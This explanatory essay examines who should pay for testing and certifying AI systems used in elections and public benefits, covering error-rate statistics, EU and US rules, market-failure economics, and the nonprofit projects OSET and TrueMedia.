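# Who pays for high-assurance AI in elections and public services

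## What high assurance means and who could pay for it

High-assurance AI is artificial intelligence that has been shown to meet a strict, stated requirement for its error rate and behaviour, both before it goes into use and throughout that use. The need is clearest in civic functions, the tasks by which a state serves or answers to its citizens, such as running elections or paying benefits. AI already does some of this work. *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management* (Juneja, 2024), a guide for election authorities, lists signature checking, biometric identification of voters and the matching of voter lists among its existing uses. It costs money to build high-assurance systems and to show that they meet their requirements.

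A voter in Mississippi who posts a ballot the day before Election Day might ask an AI assistant whether it will still count if it arrives late. For the November 2026 midterms, the correct answer was yes, provided the ballot was postmarked by Election Day and arrived within five business days after it. The US Supreme Court upheld this Mississippi rule by five votes to four on 29 June 2026 (Voting Rights Lab, *Supreme Court Upholds Ballot Postmark Grace Period Laws*, 2026). The ruling also lets 13 other states keep counting late arrivals (R Street Institute, *What the Watson v. Republican National Committee Decision Means*, 2026). In some states, though, the later deadline covers only military and overseas voters, and Congress can still change the law (PBS, *Supreme Court rules states can count late-arriving mailed ballots*, 2026). A correct answer therefore depends on the state, the kind of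 voter, the postmark, the day of arrival and the date of the question.

If the assistant wrongly answers yes, the voter relies on the post and loses their vote. If it wrongly answers no, the voter may make a needless trip to a polling place or give up on voting. Nobody can restore the vote after the count closes, and the voter may never learn what went wrong.

One bad answer about a ballot, among millions of answers about other things, hardly affects a supplier's revenue. Whelan (2026), in *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent*, illustrates this weak commercial incentive with a case from computer security. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave roughly fifty organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems. No election authority or election vendor was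 among them. Whelan explains the omission by saying that elections "aren't where the customers, liability, or revenue sit". This is her inference, since Anthropic gave no reason, and she works for an organisation that seeks support for election technology.

### A model, an application and the evidence

A company can have a very capable model and still give the Mississippi voter the wrong date. The application built on the model has to find out where the voter lives, fetch that state's current rule, apply it to the postmark, and send the voter to the election office when a fact is missing. Much of that is ordinary software and editorial work, which can fail even when the model handles election law well. Evidence that the application is correct is a separate product with its own costs, and an application may be correct for years without anyone having that evidence.

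The requirement also has to specify which errors matter. Crosscheck, a program once used in the United States to find people on more than one voter list, risked removing at least 300 eligible voters for every double vote it prevented, according to research that Juneja cites. Double voting is so rare that even a good matching program will mostly flag lawful voters. Crosscheck could still have scored well on a test that measured only whether it found matching records.

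Assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the builder, that a system meets its requirements. Certification adds a formal decision by an authorised body that a tested system meets a published standard, as happens with US voting equipment. Election officials who want to offer voters a chatbot have much less oversight and guidance to rely on. The data scientist Ioannis Ziogas described them as experimenting "in a largely unregulated space" in *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box*, a McCourt School of Public Policy interview that followed a workshop in April 2025. He wanted independent experts to audit the tools and officials to have guidance on what counts as success and how to measure error rates.

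### How many tests it takes

Engineers can formally verify some conventional software, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification and having a computer check the proof. Nobody can yet write such a proof for a language model's answers to whatever voters choose to ask, so testers instead ask the model questions and grade its answers.

Suppose a tester draws n questions at random from those voters ask, and the assistant makes no errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce no errors 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so p ≈ 3/n for large n. After n independent tests with no errors, then, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

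The table applies the rule to four standards. The last column assumes that a person who knows the law needs five minutes to mark each answer.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Wrong answers per million at that rate | Hours of marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 | 25,000 |

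At the strictest standard, marking alone would take a dozen people a year. These figures assume a test with no errors. A single error in 3,000 answers raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and the tester then needs about 4,750 answers in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

Good systems can also fail under this rule. An assistant that errs once in 2,000 answers has half the error rate allowed by a standard of 1 in 1,000, but only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without an error. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to 74%. A supplier who wants to pass reliably must build a system much better than the standard requires or pay for a longer test.

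Using another AI to mark the answers would sharply cut the hours required, but the bound must then account for the marker's mistakes. If it catches only a fraction d of the wrong answers, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so a marker that misses half of them doubles the number of tests needed. Measuring d still requires people to mark answers known to be wrong.

The arithmetic also holds only if the test questions are independent and resemble the ones voters ask, and real test sets easily break both conditions. Three thousand rewordings of the same fifty questions are closer to fifty tests than to 3,000, because an assistant that has one rule wrong will tend to get every rewording of it wrong. Small groups of voters are also easy to undertest. If 2% of the people who use the assistant are military or overseas voters, a random sample of 3,000 questions will include about 60 of theirs, and 60 answers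 without errors support an upper bound of only 5% on the error rate for that group. An assistant could therefore meet the overall bound of 1 in 1,000 while misleading one in twenty-five of these voters. To rule that out, the tester has to sample the group separately and pay for the extra questions.

Test results also go out of date. A court ruling or a new statute can make a correct answer wrong overnight, even if the assistant hasn't changed. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the assistant is statistically a new one, and the old one's error-free test results are no longer a sample of its answers. Voters' questions also change as an election approaches, so a sample from March may not represent October well. An office that repeated the whole test after each of four model updates and two changes of law in a year would need 18,000 marked answers at the standard of 1 in 1,000, and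 1.8 million at 1 in 100,000.

Good design can lower that cost. An application can keep each state's deadlines in a table that officials maintain, and use the model only to match a question to the right entry. Staff can then check every entry directly and recheck one when its law changes. They still need to test the matching on a sample of questions, and to test it again when the model changes.

### What the law requires in late 2026

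Public bodies would have to buy evidence on this scale if the law required it. In the European Union, the relevant law is the AI Act of 2024, whose heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. For example, public authorities must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

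The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include elections and public benefits. The stated reason was that technical standards and national supervisors were running late. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The Act's transparency duties did start on 2 August 2026. They help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*.

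For a voter with a question about a postal ballot, the definition of high risk matters more than the postponement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, accompanied by worked examples. In the examples for *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a neutral chatbot that tells voters when and where to vote on an election authority's behalf is not high-risk, and neither is software that only scans and tallies ballots. An application that recommends a party to a voter is high-risk. The classification depends on whether the system is intended to influence votes, as *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European democracy-support group EPD, explains. But a neutral chatbot that gives the wrong deadline can still cause someone to miss the chance to vote. EPD expected the final guidelines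 by the end of 2026.

The draft covers benefits more broadly. In the Commission's examples for *Essential Services*, the high-risk class includes AI that assesses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, AI that flags claims for fraud checks, and a chatbot that gives a case handler legal answers about an individual claim. It excludes a system that only matches people to suitable services and fills in their forms. Even among the high-risk uses in Annex III, the Act provides for outside assessment bodies only in biometrics, so the provider of a benefits system assesses its own product. That is not assurance, because the builder and the checker are the same.

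The main federal rules in the United States are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum by the director of the White House budget office (Vought, 2025). They cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, civil rights, safety or access to government services. AI used to decide applications for federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI.

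The memorandum addresses outdated tests by requiring agencies to plan to reassess a system after any significant modification. It also requires a reviewer who took no part in developing the system, though that reviewer works for the same agency. Its exceptions are broad. Limited pilot projects are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written risk assessment. The Federation of American Scientists, which treated the memorandum as current guidance in 2026, found that the discretion the memorandum gives agencies makes consistent implementation harder. It does not cover the Federal Election Commission or the state and county offices that run American elections.

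Neither the AI Act nor the memorandum sets a maximum error rate. A public body that wants to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 must choose that standard itself and find the money for it.

### The possible payers

Part of the money would buy a public good, meaning something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that people can't be stopped from using if they don't pay. A published set of 3,000 questions and checked answers on ballot deadlines comes close, since any county, newspaper or AI company could use it. The assistant fits the definition less well because each answer uses computing time and the operator can restrict access.

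Since the tests recur, a payer's staying power matters as much as the size of the first cheque. Funding durability is how likely a source of money is to last through a change of government, donor or fashion. Five kinds of payer are available:

- A legislature can make an appropriation, a grant of money for a stated purpose, usually for one year.
- The agency that buys the system can write testing into the contract and pay from its own budget, although local election offices are short of resources, as the McCourt School of Public Policy interview makes plain.
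- A foundation or individual donor can pay for work that no agency has budgeted for, and can leave when its priorities change.
- Users can pay fees, which continue while the service has customers but shut out voters and claimants who cannot afford them.
- The AI company can bear the cost itself, for as long as its managers see a commercial, legal or reputational reason to do so.

Some proposals combine several of these. Whelan reports that technology companies would prefer to work with election authorities on security through a neutral, non-commercial body, which could also reach authorities that can't afford commercial protection. She proposes that civil society organisations fill this role and considers the plan ready to start, but it still needed funding in August 2026.

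## Why markets might not supply it: the economic arguments and the objections

A public body that wants an error rate below 1 in 1,000 needs a supplier who will meet that standard and prove it. Economists have several reasons to doubt that ordinary buying and selling will produce such a supplier. Each reason describes a different market failure, a case in which buyers and sellers acting in their own interest supply less or more of something than would be best for everyone. Each failure needs its own remedy, such as a way to pool money when buyers won't share a cost, or a trusted test when they can't judge quality.

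### Public goods and 8,000 election offices

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). In a 1955 follow-up, excerpted in KEI's *Social Goods*, his examples were an outdoor circus and national defence, where each person's consumption equals the whole amount supplied. The right amount of such a good therefore depends on everyone's benefit added together. Society should keep buying more until

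MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB₁ is the first person's benefit from one more unit, n is the number of people, and MC is the cost of that unit. A buyer of bread only has to compare their own benefit with the price. In a market for a public good, nobody has a reason to add up all the benefits. Asking people what the good is worth to them doesn't solve this if their answers determine what they pay, because each person then gains by giving "false signals", in Samuelson's words, which *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes.

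Suppose that 8,000 local election offices could all use the same AI assistant, and that showing it meets a strict standard costs $4 million a year, however many offices use it. Suppose the assurance is worth $1,000 a year to each office. The total benefit is $8 million a year, twice the cost, but no office would spend $4 million to gain $1,000. If the offices split the cost equally, each would pay $500, but an office that could use the results without paying would do best to keep its $500 and hope that the others paid.

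A vendor can remove that temptation by refusing to serve offices that don't pay. At a licence fee of $750, it recovers its $4 million once 5,334 offices have signed, and makes a profit of $2 million if every office signs. Samuelson's definition, as Holcombe (1997) restates it, requires only that more consumers can use the good at no extra cost, so a good behind a paywall can satisfy it. The market failure is therefore narrower than the phrase "public good" suggests. It is most severe for things that are hard to withhold once published, such as a set of checked questions, a method for measuring an AI marker's mistakes, or the discovery that a popular model gets one state's deadline wrong.

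Charging has its own drawback when offices value the assurance differently. Suppose that 800 large offices value it at $5,500 each and 7,200 small ones at $500 each, for a total that is still $8 million. An office buys if the price is no higher than its benefit.

| Price | Offices that buy | Revenue | Vendor's surplus | Benefit lost by offices left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,500 for all | 800 | $4.40m | $0.40m | $3.60m |
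| $500 for all | 8,000 | $4.00m | $0 | $0 |
| $5,000 for large, $400 for small | 8,000 | $6.88m | $2.88m | $0 |

A vendor that has to set one price will choose $5,500 and leave out nine offices in ten, although serving them would add almost nothing to its costs. Charging two prices solves the problem if the vendor can stop large offices from buying at the lower one. Sellers have sometimes done this by making the cheaper version worse. The computer scientist Ross Anderson quotes a French economist who explained in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to frighten off passengers who could afford second class. An AI vendor could likewise sell small counties a version that it tests less often, but it doesn't need to, because it can base the fee on the number of registered voters, which a county can't easily hide.

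Either of two other changes to the example would prevent even a vendor that can exclude non-payers from recovering the cost of the assurance. If negotiating each contract takes $600 of staff time, the average office's benefit falls to $400 and the total to $3.2 million, less than the assurance costs. Alternatively, most of the benefit might go to voters, with the offices counting only the reduction in complaints. If that reduction is worth $300 to each office, they would pay at most $2.4 million between them.

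Language models are largely excludable. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls them "quasi-public goods" because one model can serve millions of people but its owner can restrict access. The paper's index of "publicness" combines spare capacity, openness and net benefit to outsiders, and scores OpenAI's GPT-2 at 0.86 and its later GPT-4 at 0.37. The exact scores depend on a judgement to weight the three parts equally, but the fall illustrates that a company can choose to make its models less public as they become more valuable.

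### Quality that buyers cannot see

Even an office willing to pay may be unable to tell which assistant is worth the money. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) analysed this problem using second-hand cars, and Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) applied it to security software. In Anderson's version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who expects an even chance of either will offer $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, so only bad cars are for sale. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

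An election office comparing two chatbots is in a similar position. If it asks each one 50 questions, a chatbot that errs once in 1,000 answers has a 95% chance of a perfect score, but one that errs once in 100 still has a 61% chance. The office will often see two perfect scores and choose the cheaper product, which is likely to come from the vendor that skipped the expensive testing. The careful vendor then has to cut its testing or leave the market.

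Assurance is a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Unlike a car buyer whose engine fails, a voter misled by an AI assistant may never find out, and the election office may not either. Reputation keeps many sellers honest, but it has little effect here because failures can go unnoticed.

One objection to Anderson's analysis is that it overestimates what sellers know. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), from the security blog Financial Cryptography, argues that sellers are as ill-informed as buyers and calls the result a market for silver bullets. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much it had spent or how many incidents it had suffered. The objection probably fits many AI vendors too, since a vendor that has never run 3,000 independent tests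 can't know whether its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A rule that makes sellers disclose their quality or offer a warranty may be enough if they know that quality, but otherwise somebody has to pay to measure it first.

Independent evaluation is the usual answer in either case, but Anderson shows how it can go wrong. Under the Orange Book, an early US standard for secure computers, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. Under Europe's equivalent, the vendor paid for the evaluation, and the later international scheme, the Common Criteria, kept that arrangement. This gave vendors a reason to look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. The authorities could in principle withdraw a lax evaluator's licence, but Anderson found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. Disputed cases are not a fair sample, but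 the incentive is clear, and it would apply equally to a company that paid a laboratory of its choice to test its voter assistant.

A certificate can leave users worse off. Anderson gives the example of someone challenging a forged digital signature in court. If the signing product has a certificate, a judge may be less willing to order its maker to hand over the technical documents that could prove the forgery. A claimant who disputes a benefits decision could face the same problem if a court treated the software's certificate as settling the matter.

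### What a contract leaves out

An agency can write the kinds of quality it can measure into a contract, but the contractor will still be tempted to save money on everything else. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this choice and applies the model to private prisons. In a simplified version, a manager who puts effort e into cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), in ways that the contract can't specify. The best level of effort for the public maximises c(e) − b(e) − e. A contractor who keeps the savings maximises c(e) − e instead, and so cuts costs too far.

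A contract for a voter assistant might require fewer than one error in 1,000 answers on a random sample. The contractor can meet that target while neglecting small groups. The agency can add a separate target for military and overseas voters, but it may not think of voters with two homes, or of answers that are correct but too confusing to act on. Each new clause also makes testing more expensive.

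In the same model, a private contractor also has a stronger incentive than a government employee to improve quality, because employees usually gain little from savings or improvements. The case for in-house work is therefore strongest where hidden cuts do great harm and innovation matters little. That describes maintaining a table of ballot deadlines, but innovation matters more in developing language models, which are improving quickly. An agency could sensibly employ the people who keep the table and check the answers, and buy the model from a company.

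### Nonprofits and the limits of charity

Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) explains nonprofits by the same difficulty in judging quality. Someone who donates to food aid abroad can't see whether the food arrives, so a company's owners could keep part of the money without the donor finding out. A nonprofit is not allowed to distribute its surplus to the people who control it, so they gain less by cheating, and donors and customers have some reason to trust it. The OSET Institute, a nonprofit that develops election technology, likewise argues that the commercial market has failed elections.

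Nonprofits can't distribute profits, which removes one motive for skipping tests. Their managers may still skip tests to save effort or meet a launch date, and a nonprofit that has never measured its error rate knows no more about it than a company that hasn't measured its own. Nonprofit status therefore can't replace assurance, though Hansmann's argument is a reason to prefer a nonprofit when assurance is missing or incomplete.

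In the 1970s, Burton Weisbrod explained nonprofits as a response to the limits of majority voting. If five voters want a city to spend $1, $2, $3, $8 and $10 per person on accurate election information, three of them will vote against spending more than $3, so the city spends $3. The two who want more can support a nonprofit that supplies the rest. High-assurance AI may be a service of this kind, because most voters would probably accept a reasonably good website, while a minority cares a great deal about the last error in 10,000. A majority also may not fund the needs of people who speak a minority language. But each of the two dissatisfied voters can still wait for the other to pay, just as each of the 8,000 offices can wait for the rest.

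Lester Salamon argued in 1987 that charity has regular failings, which he called voluntary failure. It raises too little money, because people can use what it funds without giving, and its income can fall in a recession, just when more people claim benefits. Donors favour some places and groups over others, so one state's voters might get an excellent assistant while the next state's get none. Donors also decide what counts as a need, which is a serious problem in elections because a rich donor would be choosing which mistakes voters should be protected from. The last failing is amateurism, meaning good intentions in place of professional skill. This seems less of a worry where donors hire experienced engineers, though engineers are not experts in election law.

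He concluded that governments and nonprofits should work together, with taxes providing steady income and nonprofits delivering the service. One problem with this arrangement is crowding out, the tendency of one payer to give less when another gives more. If donors care only about the total spent, and a government taxes them $1 to fund the same cause, they should in theory give $1 less. Real donors also enjoy giving for its own sake, so the effect should be smaller. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated in 2011 that US charities lost about 75 cents in donations for each dollar of government grant. Nearly all of the loss came from charities cutting back their fundraising once they had the grant.

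A government grant to a nonprofit that tests civic AI could weaken the nonprofit's other sources of income and leave it short of money if the grant ends. A matching condition, under which the government pays only in proportion to what the nonprofit raises, would give it a reason to keep fundraising. Private funding could also displace public funding, because a legislature may see a foundation paying for the tests and decide that it doesn't need to.

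### The case for publicly built AI

Some writers conclude that governments should build AI themselves. *Public AI* (2024), a white paper by the Public AI Network coalition, calls for systems that everyone can use free or at cost, that the public ultimately controls, and that have lasting funding. It argues that a public option would set a floor for price and quality, so people and businesses could rely on AI without fearing that a dominant company would later raise its prices or let its service decline.

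In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) propose a US federal agency called the Centers for AI Services. It would develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications, and offer them to all US consumers at a reasonable price. Private companies would have to match or beat it. They suggest making the agency about as large as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023.

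Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) make the argument closest to civic AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They expect companies to under-invest in public goods unless governments offer lucrative contracts. They point out that the technology industry has spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and advertisements people see, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. They also want governments to hire more technical staff, who could build systems and better judge what contractors offer.

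Under-investment is a good argument for public money, but it doesn't settle who should build the AI. *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, by Cominassi and Bani, treats who pays, who controls and who decides an AI's purpose as separate political choices. A government could pay for tests of private models without training one itself. The agency that Sanders and colleagues propose would cost about 400 times as much each year as the illustrative $4 million of assurance. A public model would also still need each state's ballot deadlines, an application built around them, and thousands of marked answers. The white paper's plans include public auditing, with the UK's AI Safety Institute as an example, and for civic uses that may be the most valuable part.

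### The case against, and the replies

Opponents doubt that a government could build a competitive model. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, responds to the commentator Ezra Klein's proposal for a public-option model. He points to the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website, and to a tax agency that needed billions of dollars to replace obsolete software. He predicts that a government model would be out of date before it was finished.

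It would also be expensive, because the government would have to compete with the world's richest companies for scarce chips and engineers. Legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and Nighohossian expects political conditions, such as a requirement to use union labour or American equipment, to raise the cost further. Whoever held power could also influence which news sources the model trusted. Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees the proposals as part of a pattern in which every major technological revolution brings calls for political control or even state ownership.

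Advocates such as Sitaraman and Pascal answer the charge that government is slow by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. These projects show that a government can build advanced technology when it has an urgent goal and a great deal of money, but a better assistant for voters is unlikely to have either. Sanders and colleagues admit that the Webb space telescope ran billions of dollars over budget and decades late, but reply that private projects fail too. Both sides also cite HealthCare.gov. Nighohossian says it shows that governments are bad at building software, while Sitaraman and Pascal blame contracting the work out. The site was a government project that relied heavily on contractors, so the example doesn't show which explanation is right.

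Opponents can argue that competition already gives the public cheap AI. The Public AI Network agrees that services are affordable now, but expects companies to raise prices or cut quality once customers find it hard to leave. Sanders and colleagues compare this with Uber and Lyft, whose investors subsidised fares until competitors had gone. The danger for an election office depends on how easily it can switch. An office that owns its table of deadlines and its test questions can try another model fairly cheaply, although it must pay to repeat the tests. Switching is much harder if the vendor holds both. Even if prices stay low, the assurance problem remains, because competition pushes vendors to cut whatever buyers can't see.

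Regulation might achieve the same ends for less. Sanders and colleagues concede that strong rules, introduced quickly, could remove the urgent need for public AI, but they saw no sign of such rules in 2024. The EU and US rules now in place still set no maximum error rate. Governments could also buy what they need, and Nighohossian agrees that they should use AI tools. Sitaraman and Pascal counter with the example of US defence contracting, where suppliers that deliver late and over budget keep winning work because they have few competitors. Their objection applies less where many companies can build an application on several competing models.

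The advocates' weakest reply is on political control. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that a public AI agency would face "shifting political winds" and say that its administration must be different, but they don't explain how. The problem is acute for elections because the politicians who oversaw the agency would also be candidates. A government that built its own voter assistant would need an outside body to check it, for the same reason a company does.

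The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests. Nighohossian thinks governments are good at collecting and distributing data, and at running programmes under well-defined rules. Publishing accurate ballot deadlines in a form any AI company can use is this kind of work, and so is maintaining a set of checked test questions.

### When markets do supply assurance

Companies pay for assurance when they bear the cost of mistakes. Anderson describes how this worked with cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. US banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that liability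 makes companies spend money where it prevents losses.

A lost vote has no market price, so a law would have to set one. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a year and its supplier owes $500 for each wrong answer that is discovered. If one error in ten is discovered, cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 saves the supplier $450,000. If only one in a thousand is discovered, the saving is $4,500, which is not enough to pay for 250 hours of marking, even at $20 an hour. Liability that depends on complaints would therefore be a weak incentive. A regulator could instead test the assistant and base the penalty on the error rate it finds. Too high a penalty might lead suppliers to refuse all election questions, which would protect voters from wrong answers but also prevent them from getting useful information.

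Mandatory certification keeps untested products off the market, so a careful vendor no longer loses sales to a careless one. The regulator could avoid the problem Anderson found by charging vendors a fee and choosing the laboratory itself. It would also need the power to dismiss laboratories that did poor work. Each change of model requires new tests, so a slow process would leave offices using old models, and an expensive one would favour the largest vendors.

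Large buyers can also demand assurance without a new law. Anderson mentions insurers that run shared laboratories to test equipment for their member companies. Insurers lose money when equipment fails, so they have a reason to want honest results. States could do something similar for election offices. In the illustrative example with equal benefits, an average state has 160 offices and gains $160,000 a year from assurance that costs $4 million. No average state would buy it alone, but thirty could split the cost at about $133,000 each. They could sign a contract that takes effect only when the thirtieth joins, so none risks paying for the rest. An advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that meets a stated standard once someone has made it, would let them commit to the joint purchase before any vendor had built the assistant.

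The thirty states would then have to decide whether to publish their test questions and results. Publishing them would help the other twenty at almost no extra cost, but it would also give each of the thirty a reason to let somebody else pay the following year.

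## Two nonprofit AI tools for elections: OSET's assistant and TrueMedia's deepfake detector

If every state would rather use another state's tests than pay for its own, charities may have to pay for the testing. John Sebes of the OSET Institute, an election-technology nonprofit, came to a similar conclusion about AI assistants for voters in a series of posts before the 2024 election. OSET then started work on an assistant, with a budget of about $210,000 a year. Another nonprofit, TrueMedia.org, had a rich donor. It built a detector for deepfakes, which are realistic images, video and audio made or altered with AI, but closed the service ten weeks after the election.

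### Why Sebes looked to nonprofits

Sebes's case for an AI assistant starts with the workload of election offices. Voters outnumber local election staff by several thousand to one, so no office can answer everyone's questions by phone, and official websites are hard to search and often out of date. An assistant could help if it answered only from official text.

The OSET Institute's *Towards an AI Research Agenda for Elections and Beyond (Part 1)* argued that only the largest technology companies could afford to train the better language model needed. It argued that free "open" models were no substitute, because users could adjust them but couldn't see how they worked or remove the falsehoods they had learned. It also argued that the companies were unlikely to do the research, since they wouldn't profit from it. It made the same argument about an advice service for people with eating disorders,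 which would be valuable but expensive to make safe.

The White House had told every agency to request money for AI research, but Sebes argued in Part 3 that an agency outside defence and security had close to no chance of doing such research itself. He preferred one shared project to build an assistant that any agency could adapt to its own documents. Because companies lacked the motive and agencies lacked the skill, he concluded that the push had to come from technologists working for public benefit, "without expecting help from government organizations".

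One weakness in this argument is the assumption that an election assistant has to earn back its own costs. A company that sells a general assistant has already paid for the model, so it only needs to pay for the data and the checking to improve its answers about voting. Sebes's doubts about profit apply more strongly to the checking, which attracts few extra customers.

### The assistant OSET planned

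OSET had published five principles in July 2023, in *Considerations for Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023):

- Don't use general-purpose language models to talk to voters.
- Train a small model on official election material, tagged by state, and on known falsehoods labelled as false.
- Have election experts grade and rewrite the model's answers, with other models acting as critics.
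- Log questions, answers and safety interventions, and use the logs to improve the model.
- Run a closed pilot during a real election before letting the public in.

The first two principles are in tension. OSET suggested starting from a small model such as the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, which is itself a general-purpose model trained on public text in many languages. The principles also include no maximum error rate or requirement for an outside checker, so a system could follow all five without providing assurance.

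In Part 2 of his series, Sebes went further. He wanted a new kind of model, trained without the mass of internet text that teaches existing models to repeat falsehoods. It would answer similar questions consistently, cite its sources and decline off-topic questions. A second assistant, trained on election rumours, would answer people who asked whether a rumour was true.

*Election Truths and Trustworthy Agents* describes Sebes's later, more modest design. An existing language model would write the sentences, but every fact would come from a closed collection of laws, court rulings and official procedures, with news articles and social media posts excluded. A "Pit Crew" of election experts would keep the collection up to date. This design avoids the cost of building a new model, the largest in Sebes's original argument, but the experts would still need salaries.

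OSET called the assistant Ella. Sebes wrote that work had begun and invited readers to send the message "Ella?" to hear about the formal announcement first. He named no pilot users in that post and gave no test results or accuracy figure.

OSET had little money to test its assistant. In 2024 it had an income of $258,800, an operating budget of $209,700 and no grant much above $30,000, according to *OSET Institute*, a profile by the charity-data company Impala. If an election expert costs $40 an hour, the 250 hours of marking needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost $10,000. OSET could have afforded that for one state, but separate tests for all fifty would have cost $500,000, more than twice its annual budget.

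### TrueMedia: one donor and one election

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, founded TrueMedia.org to identify political deepfakes in 2024. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, paid for its entire first year, according to Kim's *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*. About 15 people worked on it, including volunteers and interns. They built six detection models and combined them with detectors from companies and universities. News organisations got access in April 2024. TrueMedia opened the tool to the public for free on 18 September, as it announced in *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024).

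NewsNation reported that TrueMedia claimed an accuracy of about 90% on its website. Even at that accuracy, many alarms can be false when most of the submitted items are genuine. If users submit 1,000 items, of which 100 are fake, a detector that is right about 90% of the fakes and 90% of the genuine items will flag 90 of each, so half of its alarms will be false. A journalist can treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, but a voter might take it as proof that a real video of a candidate is fake.

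The service closed in January 2025, less than four months after it opened to the public. Etzioni told GeekWire, in *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open-source its AI deepfake detector*, that it closed partly because it was expensive to run, though he gave no figure. The team had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but decided that neither fitted its charter. It had also planned TrueMedia as a project for 2024. In its closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), the team said that the service had analysed more than 60,000 items and that its mission was accomplished.

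Demand may also have been weaker than Etzioni expected. "There wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about," he said, although he still thought society was unprepared for a large attack. A donor who pays to prevent a disaster may find it hard to justify a second year of funding when the disaster doesn't come, even if the danger remains.

Two weeks after the closure, TrueMedia published its detection models, web application and social media bot under a licence that also allows commercial use (*Open source release*, 2025). Somebody still had to run the service and update the detectors as image generators improved. Georgetown University took this on later in 2025, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown’s McCourt School*. Camp's foundation still supports TrueMedia, which has replaced its public service with a test version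 for people who request access.

AI companies have since taken over part of the job. Google lets people check media for the invisible watermark that its AI tools add (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). OpenAI has adopted the same watermark for its images and is previewing a public checking tool (OpenAI, 2026, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*). These checks are useful for images from companies that cooperate, but a forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark.

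General chatbots were a poor substitute for a deepfake detector in 2026. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said the chatbots his team tested often judged AI-made images to be real, including images they had made themselves.

### How well commercial assistants answer voters

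OSET's rule against general-purpose models was consistent with the evidence at the time. In AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), testers judged more than half of the leading models' answers inaccurate, which led to headlines such as PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*.

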